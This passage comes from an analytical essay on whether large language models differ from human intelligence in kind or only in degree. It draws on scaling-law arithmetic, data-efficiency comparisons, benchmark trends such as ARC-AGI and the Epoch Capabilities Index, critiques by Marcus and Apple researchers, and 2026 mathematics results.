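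Retraining doesn't answer the claim about imitation, as Byrnes points out, because the learning would come from the code that collects the data and updates the weights. Byrnes expects somebody to invent a good algorithm of that kind eventually. Retraining still matters to whether LLMs can become generally intelligent. It would have to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. If it worked well enough, the remaining difference from a person would be the speed and cost of learning, since people learn from a mistake the same day.

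Byrnes also doubts that LLMs cut off from new human data could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. A commenter pointed to a new system that appeared to make mathematical progress this way. Byrnes replied that the system relied on a program to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one.

Models have begun to change their own weights without ordinary training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its weights and graded answers. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that the model found an internal pattern that distinguished the answers it finished from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Downes (2026) reports in *Language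 Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that the researchers also had the model repair a damaged copy of itself, and that larger models did better at this task. Downes quotes their view that the separation between training and use "is a limit of our tools".

The experiment supports that view, because the improvement lasts after the session ends. But learning to finish an answer in time is very different from learning linear algebra. The edit helped the model make better use of what it had already learned, and nothing suggests that the edit added a new concept.

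### How many examples does a model need?

Changing weights does not guarantee fast learning. DeepMind's 2015 deep Q networks played each Atari game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the professional tester used for comparison practised for about two hours. LLMs also need far more text than people do. Someone who reads an 80,000-word book every week for 30 years gets through about 125 million words. Recent leading models have trained on 10 trillion words or more, which is at least 80,000 times as much.

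Benson-Tilsen predicted that in the next few years no LLM trained on 300 times less data than the models of 2025 would match them. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less, because he meant about ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age 40. By the figures above, that would be 1.25 billion words, or 8,000 times less.

Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train models on at most 100 million words, roughly as much language as a child encounters. With design changes and repeated passes through the data, some models have reached about the level of GPT-2, which trained on about 7 billion words, or about 70 times as many. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far weaker than current models. The result does show that much of the inefficiency comes from how developers train transformers rather than from the transformer itself, but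 it doesn't show that a model able to do a professional's job could be trained with a similar reduction in data.

The comparison is much closer within a context. A model can often pick up a notation from a few examples, but it uses concepts it learned from those trillions of words. Deciding between Byrnes and the optimists would require measurements on material for which a model does not already have the concepts.

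### Notes against new weights

A direct test would give two copies of a model the same long experience of an unfamiliar field. Both copies would take notes, but only one would also have its weights updated through regular training on that experience. People would learn the same material for comparison, and the people and both copies would attempt new problems after 10, 100 and 1,000 hours.

- If the copy with notes keeps improving for as long as the people do, and solves problems that need concepts missing from its original training, then notes and context can stand in for changing weights.
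- If it levels off while the retrained copy continues to improve, they cannot, at least for that model.
- If both copies level off and the people do not, changing the weights was not the missing part, and Benson-Tilsen's diagnosis becomes more plausible.

The Earthborne Rangers test gives only weak evidence about whether models keep improving with more practice. Until September, Epoch AI ran it with 18 playthroughs as well as with ten. The extra practice made little difference, but most of those models had hardly learnt from ten. Epoch AI then dropped the longer runs because of their cost, so we don't know whether Opus 5.5, which did learn from ten, would have kept improving.

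## Do scaling curves show a ceiling?

Nobody has tested a model with fixed weights over 1,000 hours of practice, but researchers have found that language models' prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training computation increases a millionfold. That curve is a natural place to look for signs that LLMs are approaching a ceiling.

### The arithmetic of a scaling law

A scaling law for computation usually has the form

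*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *aC*^(−*b*).

- *C* is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses.
- *L*(*C*) is the loss, which measures prediction error. It is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces of text that actually came next, so a perfect prediction adds nothing and a confident mistake adds a lot.
- *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Part of it belongs to the text, since nobody can be sure whether a stranger will order tea or coffee. Any pattern that the method cannot learn adds to it too, and the fitted number does not separate the two.
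- *aC*^(−*b*) is the reducible error. The number *a* sets its size, and *b* sets how fast it shrinks.

If *b* is 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the reducible error by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation.

The value 0.05 comes from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Their formula has no floor, so *L*∞ is zero. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a floor of about 1.7 in DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study. Their other figures imply that *b* is about 0.15 when a developer divides computation well between more weights and more data. With that value, halving the reducible error takes only about a hundred times more computation.

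| Increase in computation | Reducible error left if *b* = 0.05 | Reducible error left if *b* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 71% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 35% |
| 1 million times | 50% | 13% |
| 10 billion times | 32% | 3% |

The two fits agree more closely than they appear to in the table. A loss of 2.7 is 1.0 above the Chinchilla floor, and ten times the computation removes 0.29 of that. The total falls to 2.41, a drop of 11%, the same as in the 2020 formula. The two formulas give nearly the same predictions over the range that both teams measured, but very different ones far beyond it.

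### Steady progress or a wall?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". Both axes of OpenAI's 2020 chart are logarithmic, so the error seems to fall steadily, although halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the computation. Ord points out that the resources needed grow as the twentieth power of the accuracy, and that computer scientists would rarely call such a problem tractable. He told 80,000 Hours that the industry had managed one halving, that a second would take another million times the computation, and that if anyone wanted a third, "probably it's game over".

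Ord estimates that training computation grows fourfold a year. At that rate, the next millionfold increase would take ten years. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training computation grew only 2.5-fold a year, the same increase would take fifteen years.

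According to Ord, people such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei looked at the same curve and bet on scale because they saw how much room there was to spend more. A big company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and a system that could do half of all human work would repay the cost.

Small reductions in loss have also accompanied large changes in what models can do. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the 2020 formula, each step cut the loss by only 19%, yet anyone who used the models noticed the difference. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 raises the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%.

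Pessimists and optimists both read the curve correctly, but pessimists measure progress per dollar while optimists measure it per year. According to the formula, the reducible error keeps shrinking for as long as someone keeps paying, so the obstacle for prediction error itself is cost.

### From prediction error to ability

However, prediction error does not directly measure general intelligence. The loss is an average over all text, most of which takes little thought to predict. Suppose that one piece of text in 100,000 depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer there from 1% to 99%. Its average loss falls by about 0.00005, which is too little to notice on a chart.

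In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. These abilities seemed to arrive suddenly, with models typically performing at chance up to a certain size and far better beyond it. *Emergence* (2025) traces the definition to "More Is Different", an essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a large enough change in quantity produces a change in quality.

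Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the scoring. If an answer is ten pieces long and earns credit only when every piece is right, a model that gets each piece right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per piece it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. The ability improves gradually, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of claimed jumps that disappear when researchers plot a smooth measure, such as the probability of each piece.

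That reply probably explains many of the jumps, but not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains even under smooth measures. The review concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a more ordinary explanation, that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt and following instructions. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes even in miniature models, so a jump does not require a large model.

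A score that has stayed at zero through several increases in scale may still rise at the next one. Du and colleagues' result suggests a way to state exactly when it would. Suppose an ability appears when the loss falls to some level *L**. If *L** is above *L*∞, the method needs a finite amount of computation, (*a*/(*L** − *L*∞))^(1/*b*), to reach it. If *L** is at or below *L*∞, no amount of computation is enough, and the method differs in kind from one that could do the task.

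The computation needed rises steeply as *L** approaches the floor. If *b* = 0.15 and a model's loss is now 0.2 above the floor, reaching an ability that appears at 0.1 above the floor takes about 100 times as much computation. An ability that appears at 0.05 takes about 10,000 times as much, and one at 0.01 takes about 500 million times as much.

Nobody knows the floor nearly that precisely. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's data in 2024 and estimated it at 1.82 instead of 1.69. An ability that requires a loss of 1.75 would be attainable if the floor were 1.69 but permanently unattainable if it were 1.82. Nobody knows *L** for general intelligence either, or whether a single value exists. Developers can also add abilities without lowering the loss on text, and much of their progress since 2024 has come that way.

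### Training by reward and thinking for longer

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in preview in September 2024, to write long chains of thought. This gave developers two new ways to use more computation. They could extend this training or have the model think longer each time it ran. OpenAI charted o1's scores on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, against the computation used in each way.

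Ord compared how steeply the score rose with more thinking and with more reinforcement learning. A hundred times more thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The curve for o3, the next model, was similar. Ord also estimates that ten times the reinforcement learning improves the score about as much as three times the thinking.

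In his account, most of the improvement over ordinary models came from the thinking. Reinforcement learning raised scores somewhat even for answers of the same length, but it helped more by making much longer chains of thought useful, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. It added perhaps 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, which a developer pays only once, while a chain of thought 30 times as long makes every answer cost 30 times as much.

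Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning with little added computation because they started from almost none. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for learning from text. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise the total from two units to eleven, or 5.5 times as much computation for the whole training run. Ord's rough guess is that matching the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by scaling reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase, which no one could supply.

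These estimates are poorly supported, as Ord partly acknowledges. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, other companies publish little, and a contest with a maximum score of 100% is a poor measure of progress. The estimates also assume that only the amount of training changes, but developers keep changing the tasks and rewards too.

In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord doesn't rule out new forms of scaling, each taking over as the last runs down, so that a series of S-shaped curves adds up to a long rise. He expects scale to matter about half as much to progress as it has since 2020, with appreciable slowing from 2027. A reader, Ben West, asked whether straight-line progress through the end of 2026 would be evidence of a new curve. Ord thought progress could continue for a while without one because there was room for two more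 tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, so 2026 is a weak test of his view.

### Six points a year, then fourteen

Individual benchmarks tend to top out within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so measuring a longer trend requires combining them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that models can be placed on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

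| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o (updated) | August 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The highest score does not appear to be reaching a plateau. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that it rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since. Epoch's trend line reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 is therefore near the top of the expected range, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is "just one data point".

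The acceleration may not extend to every kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found it in three of four measures (the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests). All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward good ones. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and its scores kept rising at their earlier pace. Only about a year of earlier data was available for comparison, so the analysis could have missed a small change.

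The index also has no score that corresponds to general intelligence, and each new benchmark extends it upwards. It could rise by 14 points a year indefinitely while models remained unable to do something that none of the benchmarks tests.

### How much of the rise comes from scale?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an estimate from Epoch AI's work of about 15 index points for every tenfold increase in training computation. If computation grows fourfold a year, scale should add 9 points a year, which would be nearly two thirds of the recent rise, with new techniques supplying the rest. But the same calculation also gives 9 points a year for the period before reasoning models, when the index rose only 6 points a year. Either the estimate is too high or training computation for the leading models of that period grew less than fourfold a year.

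DeepSeek's models V3 and R1 allow a cleaner comparison because they share a base network. R1, the later reasoning model, scores 140, and V3 scores 133. The gain of nearly 7 points came from reinforcement learning and longer answers, with little extra training computation. By the estimate above, getting the same gain from scale alone would have taken almost three times the computation.

Researchers often combine the two sources of progress into effective computation, which is actual computation multiplied by the savings from better techniques. In Ord's 2025 figures, computation grew fourfold a year and the savings were threefold a year, so techniques accounted for about 40% of the growth. The savings are very uncertain. An article in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year and a range from twofold to fiftyfold. If computation grows fourfold a year, techniques would account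 for between a third and three quarters of the total growth across that range. Much of the savings may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

It may not be possible to divide the credit for progress between better algorithms and more computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one piece at a time. A modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM to reach the same loss at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The advantage grew with scale, so both the new design and the larger training runs contributed to it. The paper attributes 88% of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 (measured logarithmically) to two changes whose benefits grow with scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla study's better balance between weights and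 data. The experiments were much smaller than the largest real training runs, so the 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show that the measured efficiency gain from new training techniques can depend on the scale at which they are tested. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025, then uses new techniques to train a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old techniques would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. But with only 10²⁵ operations, the new techniques match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times.

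The comparison with LSTMs also shows how a better design can overtake a method whose error is still falling. The LSTM needed a larger and larger multiple of the transformer's computation to keep up. In this it resembles the invented method C, which requires too much computation but is not unable in kind. Ord suspects that some future design might overtake the transformer in the same way, since people reach general intelligence without reading the internet.

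The mixture of causes could hide a ceiling, because the index tracks whatever developers are building at the time. If one fixed design levelled off and another replaced it, the line could continue straight through the change.

### One published wall

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, argues that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI and that "the mathematics proves" a wall exists. The evidence is a curve of scores against computation on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Shukla uses a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. The curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ operations, after which each tenfold increase in computation adds only a point or two, and it levels off near 95%.

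By Shukla's own figures, Claude 4.1, one of the models the curve is based on, had already used roughly 10²⁵ operations. If a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro meant AGI, the curve would show that scaling had just reached it. The curve can support the conclusion that scaling falls short of AGI only if 90% does not mean AGI, and in that case levelling off at 95% is little evidence about AGI either.

The ceiling comes mostly from the choice of formula. Shukla drew an S-shaped curve through data points for two models, and two points cannot determine the height at which such a curve flattens. For the curve's steepness, Shukla used the value 0.34 from the Chinchilla study, but that value applies to adding weights. The study implies about 0.15 for computation. With 0.34, a tenfold increase in computation removes 54% of the reducible error instead of 29%, so the curve flattens much sooner.

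Scores on any test with a maximum of 100% must flatten as they approach it, so this flattening does not show that models have reached the limit of their abilities. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 144 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and fifteen months later the best model scored 30 points higher. Shukla's point about cost is sounder, but Shukla also expects progress to continue through longer thinking, better training after the first stage and new designs.

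### Can enough quantity become a new quality?

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider what would happen if growth in effective computation continued. They multiply yearly growth of 1.5-fold in hardware, 2.5-fold in investment and threefold in algorithms, and round the product down to ten. A decade at that rate would multiply effective computation by ten billion. Where one copy of a model can run today, more copies could then run than there are people.

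Running more copies of a model completes more of the work it can already do. It also helps with tasks on which one attempt in a thousand succeeds, provided that someone can recognise the success. But extra copies, like extra votes, don't help where every copy makes the same mistake, so they are not equivalent to a more able model.

Genewein and colleagues also expect the growth to make possible larger training runs, teams of agents and longer thinking, which could unlock abilities that no present system has at any price. They are fairly confident about how much computation there will be, but they don't treat this stronger claim as settled. They write that capabilities might grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between, that scaling laws have predicted well over a limited range and sometimes break down, and that the present approach may meet its limits by 2030. Even for prediction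 error, a ten-billionfold increase in training computation would leave either 32% or 3% of the reducible part, depending on which formula one extends.

### Two curves through the same points

More careful curve-fitting would not settle whether there is a ceiling. In an invented example, a developer wants a model to fail at no more than 5% of a set of tasks, and measures its failure rate before and after each of four tenfold increases in size. Two formulas fit the measurements almost equally well. After *k* increases, the first gives a failure rate of 80 × 10^(−0.1*k*) per cent, which would eventually reach the goal. The second gives 10 + 70 × 10^(−0.125*k*) per cent, which never falls below 10%.

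| Tenfold increases | Formula without a floor | Formula with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 49.4% |
| 3 | 40.1% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 32.1% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 13.9% |
| 13 | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Through the fourth increase, the formulas differ by at most about one percentage point. With 500 tasks, chance moves the measured rate by about two points, so both formulas fit the data. Yet one predicts that the model will reach the goal after thirteen increases, and the other predicts that it never will. The floor would begin to show after several more increases, but each costs ten times as much as the last, so the developer would have to pay for most of the thirteen before learning whether the goal could be reached.

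Real data have the same weakness. Epoch AI fitted eight formulas to its measures, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models did best, but several formulas that bend upwards predicted later models about as well. Epoch AI judged the formulas mainly on forecasts six months ahead, which is a sensible test for forecasts of that length but not for much longer ones.

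Results on individual tasks are more informative than the average score. If the error rate has a floor, models should increasingly fail the same tasks as they scale, while approaching perfect scores on the rest. If it doesn't, even the hardest tasks should show some improvement, perhaps first in partial credit or an occasional success. Researchers could then look for what the tasks that models keep failing have in common. Some will have wrong answer keys, but a group that all require a concept missing from the training data would be much more interesting.

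A critic who has named a barrier can also predict which tasks will not improve. The best test is to remove the barrier and change nothing else. Liu and colleagues did something like this when they gave the network planetary orbits as ordinary coordinates instead of arbitrary codes. For an LLM, one could train several sizes of a single design, with and without the supposedly missing part, and compare their curves. If the part lowers the error floor on the predicted tasks, and larger models without it do not, the critic has good evidence of a difference in kind over the range tested. If the plain models catch up at a larger size, the part only saves computation.

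## What happened to the tests said to mark a difference in kind?

Several critics of deep learning have cited tasks that models failed as signs of a lasting limit. Many of these claims can now be checked. Models do some of the tasks well but still struggle with others, and a few of the tests had flaws that make their results hard to use.

### What one result is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh each result. It multiplies the odds that the gap is one of kind rather than degree by a ratio of two probabilities:

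odds after = odds before × *P*(result if kind) / *P*(result if degree).

Suppose someone thinks a difference in kind is as likely as a difference in degree, and gives a model a 10% chance of passing a certain test if the difference is in kind and a 50% chance if it is in degree. A pass multiplies the odds of a difference in kind by 0.10/0.50, from 1:1 to 1:5, so its probability falls from 50% to about 17%. A failure multiplies the original odds by 0.90/0.50, which raises the probability to about 64%. The chance of a pass given a difference in kind is 10% rather than zero because a model might pass without general intelligence, for instance by training on thousands of similar puzzles.

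Failures soon after a test appears are much weaker evidence of a difference in kind. Designers tend to pick tasks that current models fail, so an early failure might be 99% likely if the difference is in kind and 90% likely if it is in degree. Such a failure would raise the probability of a difference in kind from 50% to only 52%.

People have to settle both probabilities before they see the result. If a critic would answer any pass by saying that the test never required intelligence, then for that critic a pass was equally likely either way, so neither a pass nor a failure should change the odds. The same goes for an optimist who would blame every failure on a badly written prompt.

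### Marcus's wall

In 2022, when GPT-3 was the best-known LLM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus) that deep learning was only a small part of what trustworthy AI would need. He wanted to combine it with symbol manipulation, which symbolic AI and ordinary programs use.

| Marcus's claim in March 2022 | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep learning has not replaced a single radiologist, despite Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that it would outdo them within five years | Right about the forecast. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025 |
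| GPT-3 cannot reason about the most basic everyday matters | True of GPT-3, not of current models |
| Deep learning struggles even with arithmetic | Out of date. In 2025 GPT-5 could usually add up 2,000 numbers in one turn |
| Larger models are more fluent but no more trustworthy | Partly right. Models make fewer factual errors but still invent things |
| Scaling may be approaching its limits | Wrong so far, though developers no longer rely on size alone |
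| Deep learning often stumbles on anything new | Much less true than it was |
| Scaling may not deliver safe driverless cars | Driverless taxis work in some cities, but scaling is only part of the reason |
| Hybrids of networks and symbols are the best way forward | Depends on what counts as a hybrid |

The claim about scaling is the hardest to judge. Marcus wrote that larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. GPT-4 was clearly better at all three a year later, but much of the progress in reasoning since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning and longer thinking. His claim is therefore still defensible if it is read as saying that size alone would not be enough. He also hedged with "may" and "perhaps", which makes him harder to refute but earns him less credit where he was right.

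Marcus's main example of novelty was NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. In a 2021 contest, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries three to one. Marcus suspected that this was because the game generates a new dungeon every time, so a player can't memorise it and has to reason about what the objects do. In a 2024 test, the best LLM got less than 2% of the way through NetHack, but that model is long out of date. In 2026, researchers released a set of games that the models have never seen, which is a better check on his explanation.

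Marcus now argues mostly about reliability and money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, November 2026), he accepts that LLMs may be improving but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested in them. He still finds them poor at following instructions. He cites a 29% fall in Nvidia's share price over six months as a sign that a bubble is bursting. The mistake he singles out is that he expected high valuations to end sooner.

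Share prices are weak evidence about a difference in kind, because investors can lose money on a technology that works, as many did on British railways in the 1840s. His point about reliability now concerns the speed of improvement, which is a question of degree.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, then the first grid of a new pair, and the solver has to draw the second exactly. In an invented example, the second grid of each pair contains only the largest shape from the first, recoloured red. In a 2024 study, the average person solved about 64% of the harder public puzzles.

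Version 2, from March 2025, uses the same format with more complicated rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a study in which between two and ten people attempted each task. The study showed that people can solve all of the tasks without prior training, although a typical participant solved only about 60%.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with how many people new to the game need. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline.

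| Version | System | Date | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | |
| 1 | o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 75.7% | Under $10,000 in all |
| 1 | o3 (preview), 172 times the computation | December 2024 | 87.5% | |
| 2 | Best contest entry | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 a task |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 a task |
| 2 | Poetiq's system | December 2025 | 54% | About $30 a task |
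| 2 | Best contest entry | December 2026 | 91.25% | |
| 3 | Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra, own notes only | September 2026 | 62.7% | $26,000 in all |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept | September 2026 | 99.9% | $19,000 in all |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2, own notes only | December 2026 | 81.2% | |
| 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning kept | December 2026 | 100% | |

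The o3 scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI had trained that system on the public training puzzles, and the o3 it later released was a different version. Adaline's *ARC-AGI In 2026* gives the figures for Opus 4.5. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system won the latest contest and that three other teams also passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Contest entries must run offline on modest hardware. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four GPUs for twelve hours.

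The puzzles are good evidence of a barrier for models that have only learnt to predict text and that answer without writing out any reasoning. Such models still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026, after years of enormous growth. The puzzles are much weaker evidence against LLMs as people now use them, because scores rose sharply once models began to reason before answering.

Version 3 shows that an early failure can mislead. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, which The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributed to recurring errors in their reasoning. But much of the trouble came from the harness, the program that passes observations to the model and carries out its moves. The official harness kept only the notes that a model chose to write for itself. For OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the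 ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), researchers let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything seen so far, and uses it to plan moves. Claude models scored 99% on the public games this way. So the models had lacked something, but it was easy to add without changing their weights.

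Before the launch, staff at ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, hypothesised that efficiency would still separate people from AI, because an AI would need far more exploration even when it eventually solved a game. They set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra beat that baseline on 96% of levels when it could keep its reasoning, and it needed about half as many actions on average.

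With the earlier probabilities of 10% and 50%, this result would lower the probability of a difference in kind from 50% to 17%. That is probably too generous to the optimists, because developers could practise on the public games. If practice raises the chance of a pass, given a difference in kind, to 25%, the probability of such a difference falls only to 33%. Version 2 has a similar weakness. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard, so a good part of the test does not require anything like general intelligence.

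ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it has not changed its standard. The games are small and predictable, and each has a definite goal. Chollet's standard also includes every kind of efficiency. Human players cost the testers about $13 a game, while Astra's run cost $19,000 for a few dozen games, or hundreds of dollars each.

The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will test whether systems can invent new ideas. Models will presumably do badly at first, which will show very little, because the test's designers are looking for tasks that models can't do.

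These results also bear on Marcus's case for hybrids. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program without any neural network that solved 13.33% of version 2's public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it did better than either alone. Frieder's agents, which are LLMs, solve the puzzles by writing and testing programs, and programs manipulate symbols. In 2022 Marcus counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it joined a network to a tree search, so by his standard these agents probably qualify too. But engineers did not have to supply all the symbols. Astra invented its own algebraic shorthand for the objects and moves in each game. (Whether such systems still count as language models is a separate question.)

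### The collapse on Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models do not really reason. The researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. These included the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, in which several pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. The researchers compared models that write out their reasoning with versions of the same models that do not.

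On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models wrote more up to a point, then wrote less, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

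Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a paper that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author. Its strongest objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers scored the models' answers as failures. Any system would fail an unsolvable puzzle under that scoring, so these results are not evidence for or against a limit in kind on LLMs.

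The other objection was that the models had to list every move of the Tower of Hanoi within a limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a move, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit. But ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing there. The limit therefore explains the failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse itself. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that solves 15 disks, which is less impressive than it sounds because such programs are common in textbooks. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

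A month later, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. Once the team removed the impossible cases, models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight disks, even when producing only a few moves at a time. So Apple's researchers found a real weakness in the models of 2025, though a smaller one than the headlines suggested.

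The experiment did not show that the weakness was permanent. It included no people for comparison, and few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. Before the end of 2025, the voting system MAKER had solved the puzzle with 20 disks by asking a small, older LLM for one move at a time.

### Mathematics that nobody had done before

The designer of a puzzle knows its answer, so a model's training data might have included something similar. Open problems avoid this drawback, and in 2026 AI systems settled several that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

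In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only barely faster than *n*, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than that. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

By July, someone working with Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a map defined by polynomials has a certain determinant equal to the same non-zero number everywhere, which makes it reversible near every point, then the whole map is reversible. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

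In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a version that a computer can check. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can do better than the standard approximate methods. One such problem is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always finds a split with at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and guaranteeing even slightly more is now known to be NP-hard. *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson's account of that month's results, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

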